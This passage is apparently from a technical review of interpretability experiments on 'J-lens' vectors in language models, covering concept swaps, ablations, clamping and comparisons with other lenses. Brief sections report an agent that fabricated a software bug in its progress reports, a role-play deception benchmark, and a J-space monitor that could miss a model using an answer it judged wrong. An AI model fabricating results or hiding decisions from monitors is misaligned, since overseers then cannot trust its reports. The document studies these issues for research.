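Swaps mostly failed when the source concept was only weakly present. Gurnee and colleagues measured its presence as "workspace loading", the cosine similarity between the unmodified residual stream and the source concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the argument and readout positions. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

Part of this relationship follows from the arithmetic of the swap. The size of the change is proportional to the difference between the two concepts' amounts, so the activation changes little when the source concept is barely present. For example, exchanging 0.1 units of "seven" for 0 units of "nine" moves the activation a twentieth as far as exchanging 2 units for 0, if the vectors are otherwise alike. A low success rate at low loading would therefore be unsurprising even if the model used every J-lens vector in the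 same way. Consistent with this explanation, the original answer still ranked first after most failed swaps, and the new one often appeared further down the ranking.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low loading of number words, which the arithmetic of the swap doesn't account for. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or it may use directions for them that don't line up with the J-lens vectors of the number tokens. If the first is right, the lens correctly shows that this computation happens outside the J-space. If the second is right, the model may reason with numbers just as it does with countries, and the lens has the wrong vectors for them. A concept's absence from the lens would therefore be informative to an auditor in the first case but not in the second.

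### Arithmetic in the right order

The arithmetic experiments are more informative about numbers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. All three numbers were absent from the lens in roughly the first third of the network and then rose together, but they reached the top in the order of the calculation. With layers numbered so that 100 is the output, 21 reached the top at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the final layers.

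The researchers confirmed these locations without using J-lens vectors. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first intermediate had some other value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. Adding it at around layer 71 changed the answer to match the new value, while adding it earlier or later had no effect. The same procedure worked for the second intermediate at around layer 79, and for the final answer only in the last few layers.

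Nanda found the agreement between the two methods persuasive because it rules out many ways the lens's ordering could be spurious. He noted that the researchers sampled only some layers, so the boundaries between the steps may be less sharp than they look. The averaged vectors show where in the network each value matters, but they don't show that the J-lens vector for "21" is the direction that matters there.

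The paper swaps J-lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 on the same sum, at every token position in the upper half of the network.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| 7 for another number | Changed last addition | More likely, but 49 stayed on top |
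| 4 or 17 for another number | Changed first addition | Almost none |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the paper that the vectors do more than promote the words they name. Both rows use the same vector, "63", but the model doesn't answer 63 in either case. The result depends on which step the number replaces, because the model still has to multiply and add in one case but only has to add in the other.

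A smuggled answer can't easily produce this pair of results. As with "ant" and "6", the definition gives each swap a built-in push, which depends on inner products between J-lens vectors. If the two swaps were the same size, and these pushes alone explained why 70 won in one case and 133 in the other, it would follow that

(v₇₀ − v₁₃₃)·(v₂₁ − v₄₂) > 0

The vector for "21" would have to favour "70" over "133" more than the vector for "42" does, and there is no obvious reason it would. If nearby numbers have similar vectors, the opposite seems more likely, since 42 is much closer to 70 than 21 is. Frenchness doesn't explain this either, because 63 and 133 have no association that would lead a model from one to the other.

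In the third row, the lens never showed the 2 as a separate number. The model seems to have merged it with the multiplication sign into a single operation, "doubled", which the researchers hadn't built into the prompt. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the result accordingly.

These results also bear on the number words that never worked in the 16-function test. The J-lens vectors for 21 and 42 can clearly affect the calculation, so number vectors don't always miss the directions the model uses. The vectors for the operands 4 and 17, which appear in the prompt, had almost no effect, and the researchers infer that the first addition happens outside the J-space. Perhaps the model represents a number in the J-space mainly when it has computed that number itself. This can't be a rule for all concepts, since the country swaps worked on names that appear in the prompt. The evidence for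 it also comes from a single calculation, written in digits rather than words, and the swaps were chosen using a curated diagram of the computation.

### An unwritten country, without the lens

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested two-hop recall in the open model Qwen2.5-7B without using J-lens vectors. After three worked examples, each prompt named a city and asked for the capital of its country, so the model never had to write the country's name. Merin fitted a small subspace that distinguishes the countries, then replaced the part of the activation in that subspace with the part from a prompt about a city in another country. His procedure removes directions that only copy the input, and just before an answer it also removes directions for the answer.

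Across 1,038 pairs of prompts, the replacement moved the model to the other prompt's answer 79 percentage points more often than the same operation in a random subspace. Replacing the whole activation worked in 85% of pairs, so the small subspace accounted for most of the available effect. This supports the claim that models carry unstated intermediates and use them. It is weaker evidence that the intermediate is the country. Each country has only one capital, so directions that separate countries can also separate capitals, and the replacement may have changed both.

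In the same experiment, Merin could read the country at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole activation there didn't change the answer. The J-lens swaps act on every token position at once, so a successful swap doesn't establish that the model used the position where the lens displayed "spider".

### What the failed swaps mean for the claim

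The arithmetic and repeat-or-switch experiments include successes that the definition of J-lens vectors can't explain, which is enough to show that the vectors can redirect reasoning. There is less support for the much stronger claim that models generally reason through these vectors, because the swap failed on 30% to 46% of the two-hop questions and, even at double strength, on 91 of 192 trials in the many-function test.

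A failed swap can mean that the model reached its answer by another route. When Li and colleagues classified errors in 200 two-hop examples, they found clear signs of such shortcuts in 12% of the examples. Asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, LLaMA-2-7B answered Italy instead of England, the home of football. It seems to have relied on the question sounding Italian, without using the sport. If a shortcut happened to give the right answer, the output wouldn't reveal it, and swapping the intermediate might do nothing.

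But a swap can also fail because the J-lens has a poor vector for a concept that the model does use. This happens with names that take several tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, they couldn't change the answer by swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first pieces of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven. They then built a vector for each full name from the model's average activation just before the name would appear. Swapping those vectors changed "Russian" to "German", so the model had been using the composer to answer, and the J-lens vectors had failed to capture him.

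Every intermediate in the 50 two-hop questions was a single token, so long names don't explain the failures there. Even for a single-token name, the J-lens vector may not point in exactly the direction the model uses, and a vector that is only close would move only part of the concept. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the 7-billion-parameter model Minerva, concludes that the lens is more useful for reading than for intervening. This is weak evidence, because the study describes the automatic verdict of its own causal test as unreliable, but it is what one would expect if the vectors are approximations.

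The failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often models reason without the intermediate, because swaps can also fail when they are too small or the vector is slightly wrong. Separating these causes requires testing other directions for the same concept on the same questions. A better vector should fix the failures caused by the lens, but not those where the model skipped the intermediate.

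## Would other directions for the same concept work as well?

Some other directions work as well or better. J-lens vectors had larger causal effects than most alternatives researchers have tried, but a vector built from average activations roughly matched them, and a later variant of the lens beat them. These comparisons test privilege, the claim that a direction matters more than others carrying the same information.

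### Splitting a concept in two

A fair comparison needs a representation of the concept that is computed without the lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* obtains one by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts of the form "Tell me about rugby", recording the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The result is a difference-of-means vector, and its definition does not guarantee that it affects the output.

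They then split each concept vector into a J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a non-J-space component. The J-space component made up a median of only 6–7% of the vector's squared length across concepts and layers.

The researchers first tested these components by extending the test that turned "Soccer" into "Rugby" to 14 categories. They chose replacements from the same category but outside the model's ten most likely answers, and counted a success when the replacement reached the top five. They rescaled every change to the same size so that longer components had no advantage.

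The second was the injected-thought test, which came from an accidental observation. With no injection, and with the reply prewritten up to the point of naming the thought, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens also ranked "elephant" highly at a comma in the user's message, which suggested that the model drew its answer partly from J-space content at earlier positions. When the researchers injected J-lens vectors for 100 concepts across the user's message, the model named the injected concept in most trials. The J-space components of concept vectors worked nearly as often at their best strength. The non-J-space components produced few reports, even at strengths several times larger.

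Gurnee and colleagues built the concept vectors differently for two-hop questions. To represent China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Here they used 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained about 10–15% of the variance. They tested the swap on 90 prompts and counted it as a success when the answer implied by the new intermediate ranked first.

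| Direction swapped | Naming an item (top five) | Two-hop questions (top answer) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Non-J-space component | 5% | 28% |
| Non-J-space component, J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component was far better than the remainder at changing what the model named. On two-hop questions, it changed about twice as many answers as the remainder, which still changed roughly 25 of the 90.

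### How much of the naming result follows from the definition?

Much of the gap in the naming test follows from how the split works. Suppose the combination for "rugby" includes the J-lens vector v for the word "rugby". The closest fit leaves a remainder r at right angles to every vector it uses, so

v·r = 0

This inner product is also the average first-order effect of r on the logit of "rugby". The split therefore puts the part of the concept vector that promotes the word in the J-space component, and the remainder doesn't promote it on average. The J-space component should do better on a test that counts how often the model outputs "rugby", even if the model has no special system for reporting its thoughts.

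Rescaling the two parts to equal length also favours the J-space component. This component has 6.5% of the concept vector's squared length, so it is about 0.25 times as long as the full vector, while the remainder is about 0.97 times as long. Rescaling therefore enlarges the J-space component nearly four times relative to the remainder, and the naming test compares the two parts' effects per unit of length. In the original vector, the J-space component would need nearly four times the remainder's effect per unit of length to contribute as much.

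The injection test partly addresses this concern, because the remainder had only a weak effect even at strengths several times larger. The paper mentions rescaling only for the two report tests. If the two-hop swaps used both parts at their original sizes, the result is more impressive, because the J-space component would have changed more than twice as many answers as the remainder, at less than half its length.

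In the injected-thought test, the model produced "lightning" only where its reply named the thought. This timing seems to go further beyond the definition, but ordinary word promotion could also produce it. Suppose the injection raises the logit of "lightning" by 5 throughout the reply. Where grammar leaves almost no choice of word, the probability of "lightning" might rise from 0.000001 to about 0.00015, which nobody would notice. Where the reply is about to name a thought and many nouns are possible, the same logit increase could raise it from 0.001 to about 0.13.

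The two-hop result follows less directly from the definition, because the researchers swapped China but counted the capital, language or other fact that followed from it. The split also doesn't force the remainder to be at right angles to the vector for that answer.

### What the clamp adds

The remainder's 28% success rate has two possible explanations. Later layers might read the new concept directly from the remainder, or they might recompute it from the remainder and write it back along J-lens vectors. To tell these apart, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap while holding the original intermediate's J-space coordinates at their values from the run without intervention. These coordinates covered the tokens in the concept vector's J-space component and the token that names the concept. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

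This is the strongest step in the argument because it blocks one route while leaving the change to the remainder at full size, so differences in length or variance can't explain the drop. It is also a form of mediation test, and it suggests that most of the remainder's successes depended on J-lens vectors further along.

The same inference is much weaker in the naming test, where clamping the relevant coordinates at every position and layer brought success to zero. In the last layers, the J-lens vector for "rugby" is almost the same as the word's unembedding row, so clamping that coordinate nearly fixes the word's logit. The clamped model could hardly output "rugby" more often, whatever route the concept took through the model.

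The two-hop version avoids this problem only if the clamped tokens don't include the answer. A concept vector for China could well have "Beijing" or "Chinese" among its 25 closest J-lens vectors. Averaging over prompts with different questions should dilute any one answer but may not remove them all.

Besides blocking a route, a clamp keeps the original concept in place. Suppose later layers read both parts, giving the J-space component a weight of 0.6 and the remainder 0.4, and the model answers according to the concept with the larger total. Swapping the remainder gives the new concept 0.4. If later layers then rewrite a quarter of the J-space component to the new concept, it gains 0.15 and wins with 0.55. The clamp prevents that gain, so the swap fails every time, even though the remainder still directly supplies 0.4 of the total. A fall in the success rate from 28% to 6% therefore doesn't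 mean that the remainder has almost no direct influence. The change in the answer's logit would measure that influence better than a count of top answers.

Clamping 26 overlapping directions also holds constant anything else the model computes along them. Clamping the same number of unrelated J-lens vectors would show how much this matters.

### Vectors from other lenses

A more direct way to test whether one direction is privileged is to build several vectors for the same word and apply the same intervention to each. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with vectors from the logit lens and the tuned lens in this way. On two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens vector for an intermediate answer changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating either alternative. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along the alternatives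 in all three Claude models. This is good evidence that a direction's causal effect depends on more than which word it represents.

The template lens, which produced the successful swap of Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, was the alternative that came closest to the J-lens. Without using derivatives, it takes the average activation just before a word would appear, subtracts the mean over other words, and multiplies by the inverse covariance matrix, which reduces the weight of directions where activations vary a lot anyway. Swaps with template vectors did modestly worse than swaps with J-lens vectors on the 50 two-hop questions with single-token intermediates, and modestly better on a separate set with 53 single-token pairs.

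J-lens vectors don't have a clear advantage over every other direction for the same word. But the template may largely be a second estimate of the same direction. If activations were Gaussian, the template for a word would equal the average gradient of the probability of saying it, which is close to what the J-lens computes. Activations aren't Gaussian, and template readouts sometimes skip to the answer, as tuned-lens readouts do, so the match is only approximate.

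*R-lens* introduces a variant that seems to find better directions. It keeps the J-lens procedure but changes how gradients pass backwards through the network:

- It treats the denominator in each rescaling step as a constant.
- It treats the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function as a constant.
- Where an MLP multiplies two branches together, it divides the gradient equally between them.

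These changes are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. The resulting vectors no longer give the true first-order effect on a word's logit. Their guaranteed effect is smaller than the J-lens vector's, since no direction of the same length has a larger first-order effect.

The researchers ablated R-lens, J-lens and logit-lens vectors at the second-to-last token of each prompt on 30 two-hop questions, and sampled eight answers per question before and after. In nearly all the models, ablating R-lens vectors reduced accuracy much more than ablating J-lens or logit-lens vectors. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. In those two, the result failed to hold only when the ablation was limited to the first half of the layers.

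If this holds up, the direction with the largest guaranteed effect isn't the one the model relies on most. That is evidence against the exact J-lens vectors being privileged, but it fits the view that they approximate something the model does use. Some of the R-lens's lead may come from larger ablations, however, because it finds intermediates more strongly in early layers.

### What the network amplifies and relays

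If many circuits share J-lens directions, there should be evidence of this in the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues measured each direction's MLP gain, which is the size of the next MLP's output when given that direction, divided by the median size for random directions. The gain for J-lens vectors was about 1 in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the output. For the directions that individual MLP neurons write to, the gain stayed near 1 throughout.

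A gain above 1 follows partly from how J-lens vectors are defined. The calculation starts with a word's vector at one layer and adds the contribution of the preceding MLP to get the word's vector at the layer before. Suppose that MLP triples one of 100 directions and ignores the rest, and the later vector has an entry of 1 in each direction. The earlier vector then has an entry of 4 in the amplified direction and 1 in each of the others. The amplified direction's share of the vector's length rises from 0.1 to 0.37, so the MLP responds almost four times as strongly to the earlier vector as it would to the later one. A tenfold gain may still be more than the definition produces, but random directions are too weak a baseline to show whether it is.

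Sparse autoencoder directions give a better comparison because their definition doesn't involve derivatives of the output. Gurnee and colleagues passed each direction through the J-lens and ranked it by how sharply its scores concentrated on a few words. The top 1% had the highest gain, while the bottom half's gain stayed near 1. The ranking still uses the J-lens, but this result depends less on how the directions are defined than the gain of J-lens vectors does.

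The same experiment also gives evidence against treating J-lens vectors as special. In the early part of the middle layers, the MLPs amplified the top 1% of autoencoder directions more than they amplified J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that those autoencoder directions may be closer to the model's real shared directions, since J-lens vectors can only represent single tokens. The R-lens study repeated the amplification test on Qwen3.6-27B and found similar amplification for J-lens and R-lens vectors.

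Individual neurons follow the same pattern. The researchers divided a sample of autoencoder directions into six equal groups by lens score, then found which direction best matched each neuron's input weights. At the most favourable layer, the best match was in the top group for 42% of neurons and in the bottom group for 6%. Chance would give about 17% for each group.

A small share of attention heads seem to specialise in relaying J-lens vectors between token positions. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on how strongly it amplifies these vectors and how faithfully it copies them, so that its output for "lightning" resembles the "lightning" vector more than the vector for another word. They selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. As a control, they randomly rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors, which preserves the angles between them, and selected the best heads for the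 rotated set. Those heads scored clearly lower on both measures.

Removing the selected heads reduced the rate at which the model reported injected thoughts from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. In ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. It also changed what the lens displayed. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words remained on the list, compared with 86% for the control.

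The fall in reports when these heads are removed is good evidence that they carry much of an injected concept from the user's message to the reply. It is weaker evidence that J-lens vectors are special compared with other vectors for the same concept, because the researchers injected J-lens vectors and removed heads chosen for relaying them. A better test would inject another kind of concept vector, remove the heads that best relay that kind, and check whether reports fall as much.

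### Effects outside the J-space

Viswanath ran the injected-thought test on Llama-3.3-70B and found that the part of a concept outside the J-space could strongly affect the output while the model denied noticing it. The write-up, *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, compares the model's reports with those of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained to translate activations into English.

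Viswanath's experiment split concept vectors differently from the Claude experiments. It used the r directions that the averaged Jacobian stretches most. The J half of a concept vector was the part within those directions, and the non-J half was the rest. This method doesn't use individual tokens or a limit of 16 vectors. At r = 200, the J half had 6.1% of the squared length. This is close to Claude's 6–7%, but the two figures measure different things, so the match is weak evidence of a faithful replication, though Viswanath took it as a likely sign of one.

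The result depended on r. At r = 200 and with 16 concepts, the model named the concept in the non-J half in about 50% of trials and never named the one in the J half, the reverse of the finding in Claude. Viswanath then tried a range of values. At r = 2,000, the model named the concept in the J half in 80% of trials and never named the one in the non-J half, while the NLA named both every time. The 80% figure therefore comes from the best of several settings, which he chose after seeing the results. In his comments to the paper's authors, Viswanath says that reporting changed smoothly with r.

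At r = 2,000, the J half had about 30% of the concept vectors' squared length. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length within any 2,000 of them. The concept vectors' squared length was therefore divided between the halves much as a random vector's would be, although the model's reports did differ between the two halves.

A test with mixed vectors gives some further support. Viswanath joined the non-J half of one concept's vector to the J half of another's, using pairs such as "loneliness" and "justice". The model named a concept in only three of 12 trials, each time the one from the J half. The NLA detected both concepts in every trial.

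Injecting the non-J halves into neutral text raised the log-probability of the concept's own word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 nats (natural-log units), which multiplies the probability by at least several hundred thousand. But the model never named those concepts when asked about an injected thought.

Part of this effect follows from the definition. Cutting off the Jacobian at 2,000 directions leaves more than 6,000 others that still affect the logits, so Viswanath's non-J half can still promote the word. The lack of a report despite such strong promotion is more interesting, because it suggests that reporting a thought takes more than making its word likely. That would help answer the objection that report tests only measure the definition. But neutral text may have many natural places for the concept's name, while a reply that begins by denying any injected thought has none. Starting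 the reply with a claim to have detected something, as in the "elephant" example, would make the comparison fairer.

The two parts of a representation may also hold different information. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a difference-of-means probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly moved. Across four such properties, real examples moved these probes by three to six standard deviations, while the instruction to imagine moved them by about one at most. The J-space seems to have represented the imagined language while the rest of the activation still represented the actual one. For properties like this, the two components aren't really two directions for the same concept, and which one matters more will depend on the task.

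*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) describes a case where the decision to use an answer depended mostly on the part of the model's internal state outside the J-space. The paper studies what models do with an answer supplied by a tool, such as a calculator that gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. Some models rejected wrong answers when asked to judge them but used them anyway, at rates of 93–100% on logic problems. Kawada and Kellis split the internal state behind this decision and found that the J-space component had none of the causal effect in Llama. They reproduced the separation in Qwen. A monitor reading J-lens vectors could therefore show that the model had judged an answer to be wrong but miss that it was about to use it.

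The information behind a model's reports about who does what can also be separate from the information it uses to assign those roles. For example, "Alice deceived Bob" and "Bob deceived Alice" contain the same concepts in different roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports that interventions in the J-space shifted two of three models' outputs about roles but didn't change the information the models used to assign them. Even a direction that reliably changes a model's report may therefore not change the underlying computation.

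## What fails when the vectors are removed?

Swaps show how a model responds when someone writes along a J-lens vector, but they don't show that the unaltered model relies on that vector, which is called mediation. Researchers can test for mediation by overwriting or removing the vector and recording which tasks fail. If every task fails, the intervention has probably just damaged the model, so it is equally important to record which tasks the model can still do.

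### The language of a passage

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of this kind with eight short prose passages. Each passage is written in an obvious language but never names it. At the question's tokens, the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. The table gives the results for a Spanish passage when the Spanish vector was swapped with the French one.

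| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. Across all eight passages, answers that name the language or follow from it changed on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed.

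The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all of these conditions. Overwriting the "Spanish" vector didn't stop the model from continuing the passage in Spanish, even though "Spanish" could be read in the lens as it did so. A readable vector can therefore drive the answer to one question and have no visible role in another, so seeing a vector in the lens isn't evidence that the model is using it. *J-Space* describes the result as two routes for using the same fact, with the swap disrupting only the route used for explicit report and flexible reasoning.

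The detection result adds little to this. An exchange swaps Spanish and French, so even if it reached every token, a passage with one odd sentence would still have one. The right answer would be "yes" whether or not the model used the vectors.

Continuation is better evidence, but the model may have kept writing Spanish only because Spanish words had such a large lead in logits. Suppose the swap raises French words by 6 logits relative to Spanish ones. That changes the answer if "Hola" leads "Bonjour" by 4, but it doesn't change the output in the middle of a Spanish paragraph if the next Spanish word leads the French alternative by 12, even though the vector had the same effect in both cases. Measuring the change in logits would show whether the tasks differ in how much they depend on the vector.

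### How long is the line?

Language models can break lines at a consistent width, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven multi-line passages and asked it to continue the text with suitable line breaks, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that length written as a word. The swap replaced each count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties.

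On one passage, the swap changed the stated length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but it didn't move the line break. A clean replacement would have changed the length to 66. The lens often shows several neighbouring numbers at once, so the swap probably moved a spread of counts instead of a single one.

The first-letter task is the most informative of the three because the model never writes a number. Yet number tokens appeared in the lens at more positions than when the model had to state the length, and changing them changed a letter. This suggests the model brings the count into the J-space when it needs to use it in a further step.

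When the model only had to continue the text, the lens showed almost no number tokens, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange and could hardly have moved the line break. Adding a fixed amount of a "sixty" vector would test more fairly whether line breaking ignores these vectors. The model broke the lines at about the right place, which shows that it can use a count the lens doesn't display.

### When removing a word makes it more likely

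By definition, removing the "France" vector should make the model less likely to say "France". One experiment found the reverse.

The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence was *not* describing. They kept 63 items on which the model did both reliably, then ablated the implied concept's J-lens vector either early or late in the range of layers where the lens gives readable results.

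Late ablation made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as the definition implies. Early ablation left naming almost unchanged, but the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Removing a vector that only promoted "France" couldn't produce this result. The unaltered model seems to use the early vector to keep track of which word it has to avoid.

The researchers also chose a good control. A change of the same size along the vector for another concept in the same category raised the failure rate only slightly. This comparison matters because they had kept only items where the model gave the forbidden word a probability of at most 0.15, so any disturbance was likely to raise the failure rate somewhat. After a fivefold rise from such a low base, the model may still avoid the word most of the time. Even so, the result is some of the clearest evidence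 that the unaltered model relies on a J-lens vector for something other than saying its word.

### Removing the ten most active directions

To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position across a band of layers, without choosing a concept in advance. They did this by projecting the residual stream off each vector. They called the ablation light, medium or heavy according to the range of layers it covered.

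The researchers did not remove the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in the normal run, because doing so could make the model fail the test for a trivial reason. If the model is about to answer "Paris", removing the "Paris" vector makes that answer less likely by construction, so researchers learn nothing from the failure about how the model reached the answer.

The researchers first checked that the ablation removed the intermediate steps they had already found. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions from nearly perfect to near zero. As a control, they also removed random directions over the medium range of layers.

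At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less. The predictions it did change often depended on something the model had inferred about the passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5, left intact, as a reference.

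| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Well below unablated Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, trivia questions, summaries, translation, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
| Depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) |

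On the mathematics problems, ablation impaired the model much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. For example, once the model has written "21", later positions can read it from the text.

The ablation spares the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, which offers a second explanation. The token "21" is probably among those ten when the model is about to write it, but its vector gets no such protection when the model answers directly, because "21" is then never the next token. Writing out the steps may therefore reduce what the ablation removes as well as what the model needs to hold internally. Removing the vector for "21" at the same positions in both conditions, regardless of the likely next tokens, would separate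 the two explanations.

### Other reasons for a task to fail

The ablated model could still do five tasks, so ablation didn't disable it completely. But milder general damage could still affect some tasks more than others. If ablation gave each new token a 1% chance of going wrong, a one-token answer would fail 1% of the time, while a 100-token poem would contain at least one error 63% of the time. Summaries, translations and sonnets are all longer than multiple-choice answers and sentiment labels.

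This can't be the whole explanation, because written-out mathematics is also long and held up better than direct answers. Two-hop questions, analogies and trivia have short answers, and they failed.

The random-direction control is of limited help. In a residual stream with 8,192 entries, ten random directions hold about 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average. Ten directions chosen for being highly active should hold considerably more, so removing them makes a larger change. Unless researchers rescale the random removal to the same size, a difference in results may reflect the size of the change. The fourteen tasks use Haiku 4.5 as the reference, which gives a sense of how large a loss is but doesn't control for damage caused by the removal.

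The exemption is probably incomplete too. It covers likely *next* tokens, but J-lens vectors also represent words the model may say later. In the rhyming example, the lens showed "fight" at the start of a line ending in that word. "Fight" wasn't a likely next token there, so this kind of ablation would remove it. Some of the loss on sonnets and translations may come from removing words the model was planning to write. If a plan for a word counts as internal reasoning, that is a real finding, but the vectors' definition already makes it likely that removing the plan will reduce the use of the word.

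Near-duplicates of exempt tokens cause a similar problem. A vocabulary may contain "Paris" with and without a leading space, in capitals and in other languages. Suppose the vectors for an exempt token and one of its variants have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the activation lies along the exempt token's vector. Removing the variant's vector lowers the exempt token's lens score from 1 to 0.36, despite the exemption.

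These weaknesses matter because the tasks also differ in where the answer comes from. In all five tasks that survived, the model picks from a few options or labels, or copies from the prompt. In the seven that fell below Haiku, it has to produce the answer itself. Finding the odd one out and completing an analogy both involve comparing concepts, but only the analogy requires a word that isn't in the prompt. Exam questions with options survived, while trivia questions without them didn't. Some trivia questions need more than one step, but the ablation may still have damaged the model's ability to produce answers more than its reasoning. Asking the same questions with and without options would show how much having to produce the answer matters.

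### Keeping the task the same

A better comparison varies how much the model has to hold internally while keeping the form of the answer the same. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary results from one such test. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last.

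Ablating the J-space impaired completion when the two words were separated by longer gaps, but not when they were adjacent. The answer is a single word in both cases, so the form of the answer can't explain the difference. But completion across longer gaps may be harder, in which case any disturbance would impair it first.

Researchers can also remove the same vectors from two models and compare the effects. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They tested it, without interruption, on transcripts in which an agent had searched for software bugs, failed to find any and fabricated one. Training lowered the average dishonesty score of its progress reports from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original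 model's at 0.25.

General damage would probably have affected both models, so the improvement seems to depend on those vectors. But the researchers chose these vectors because training had made them more active, so removing them also changed the trained model's activations more. On a second benchmark, which tested deception in role-play, a similar ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of that effect doesn't depend on the training.

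The experiment with the tightest controls for size tested how models describe experience. Ablating the ten most active vectors in the early part of the readable range made two Opus models and Sonnet 4.5 describe their stream of consciousness in a more detached, mechanical style. Disturbances of the same size at the same layers and positions, including some along sparse autoencoder directions, left the style close to normal. The change in style is a further effect in that the models stayed coherent. However, "thinking" was among the top ten lens tokens at 58% of the positions and layers examined, and "feeling" at 17%. Removing those vectors should make such words rarer, which graders looking for experiential language would notice.

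### What survival shows

A model can also still perform a task after ablation because the vector is only approximate, so ablating it leaves part of the concept in place. Neel Nanda gives a possible example from a Qwen model in the same set of commentaries. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean". Subtracting the vectors for those tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and poems, but ablating them had little effect. Either ablation left too much of the representation behind, or the stronger subtraction worked by disrupting something else, which Nanda acknowledges is hard to rule out.

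The same uncertainty applies to removing the J-space as a whole. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, also in those commentaries, point out that if models have a real workspace, the J-space may leave out parts of it and include directions that don't belong. If the model can still do a task after the removal, the task could therefore depend on a part of the workspace that the lens misses.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't depend on the J-space "automatic", by analogy with what people do without deliberate focus. They suggest that this independence could serve as an operational definition of "automatic" for language models. If it did, the claim that automatic tasks survive ablation would be true by definition.

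They also propose a falsifiable criterion: a model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever later computation the context calls for. The language experiment fits this well, since naming an author requires the model to pass "Spanish" to a look-up that only the question specifies, while continuing in Spanish doesn't.

The criterion fits the fourteen tasks less well. Gurnee and colleagues class one-step recall as automatic, yet ablation reduced performance on trivia questions to below Haiku's. Performance on MMLU held up, even though the benchmark includes professional law and medicine questions that few people could answer without thinking. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. A fair test would have people who don't know the results sort new tasks by the criterion before anyone runs the ablation.

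## Do the findings hold in other models and other hands?

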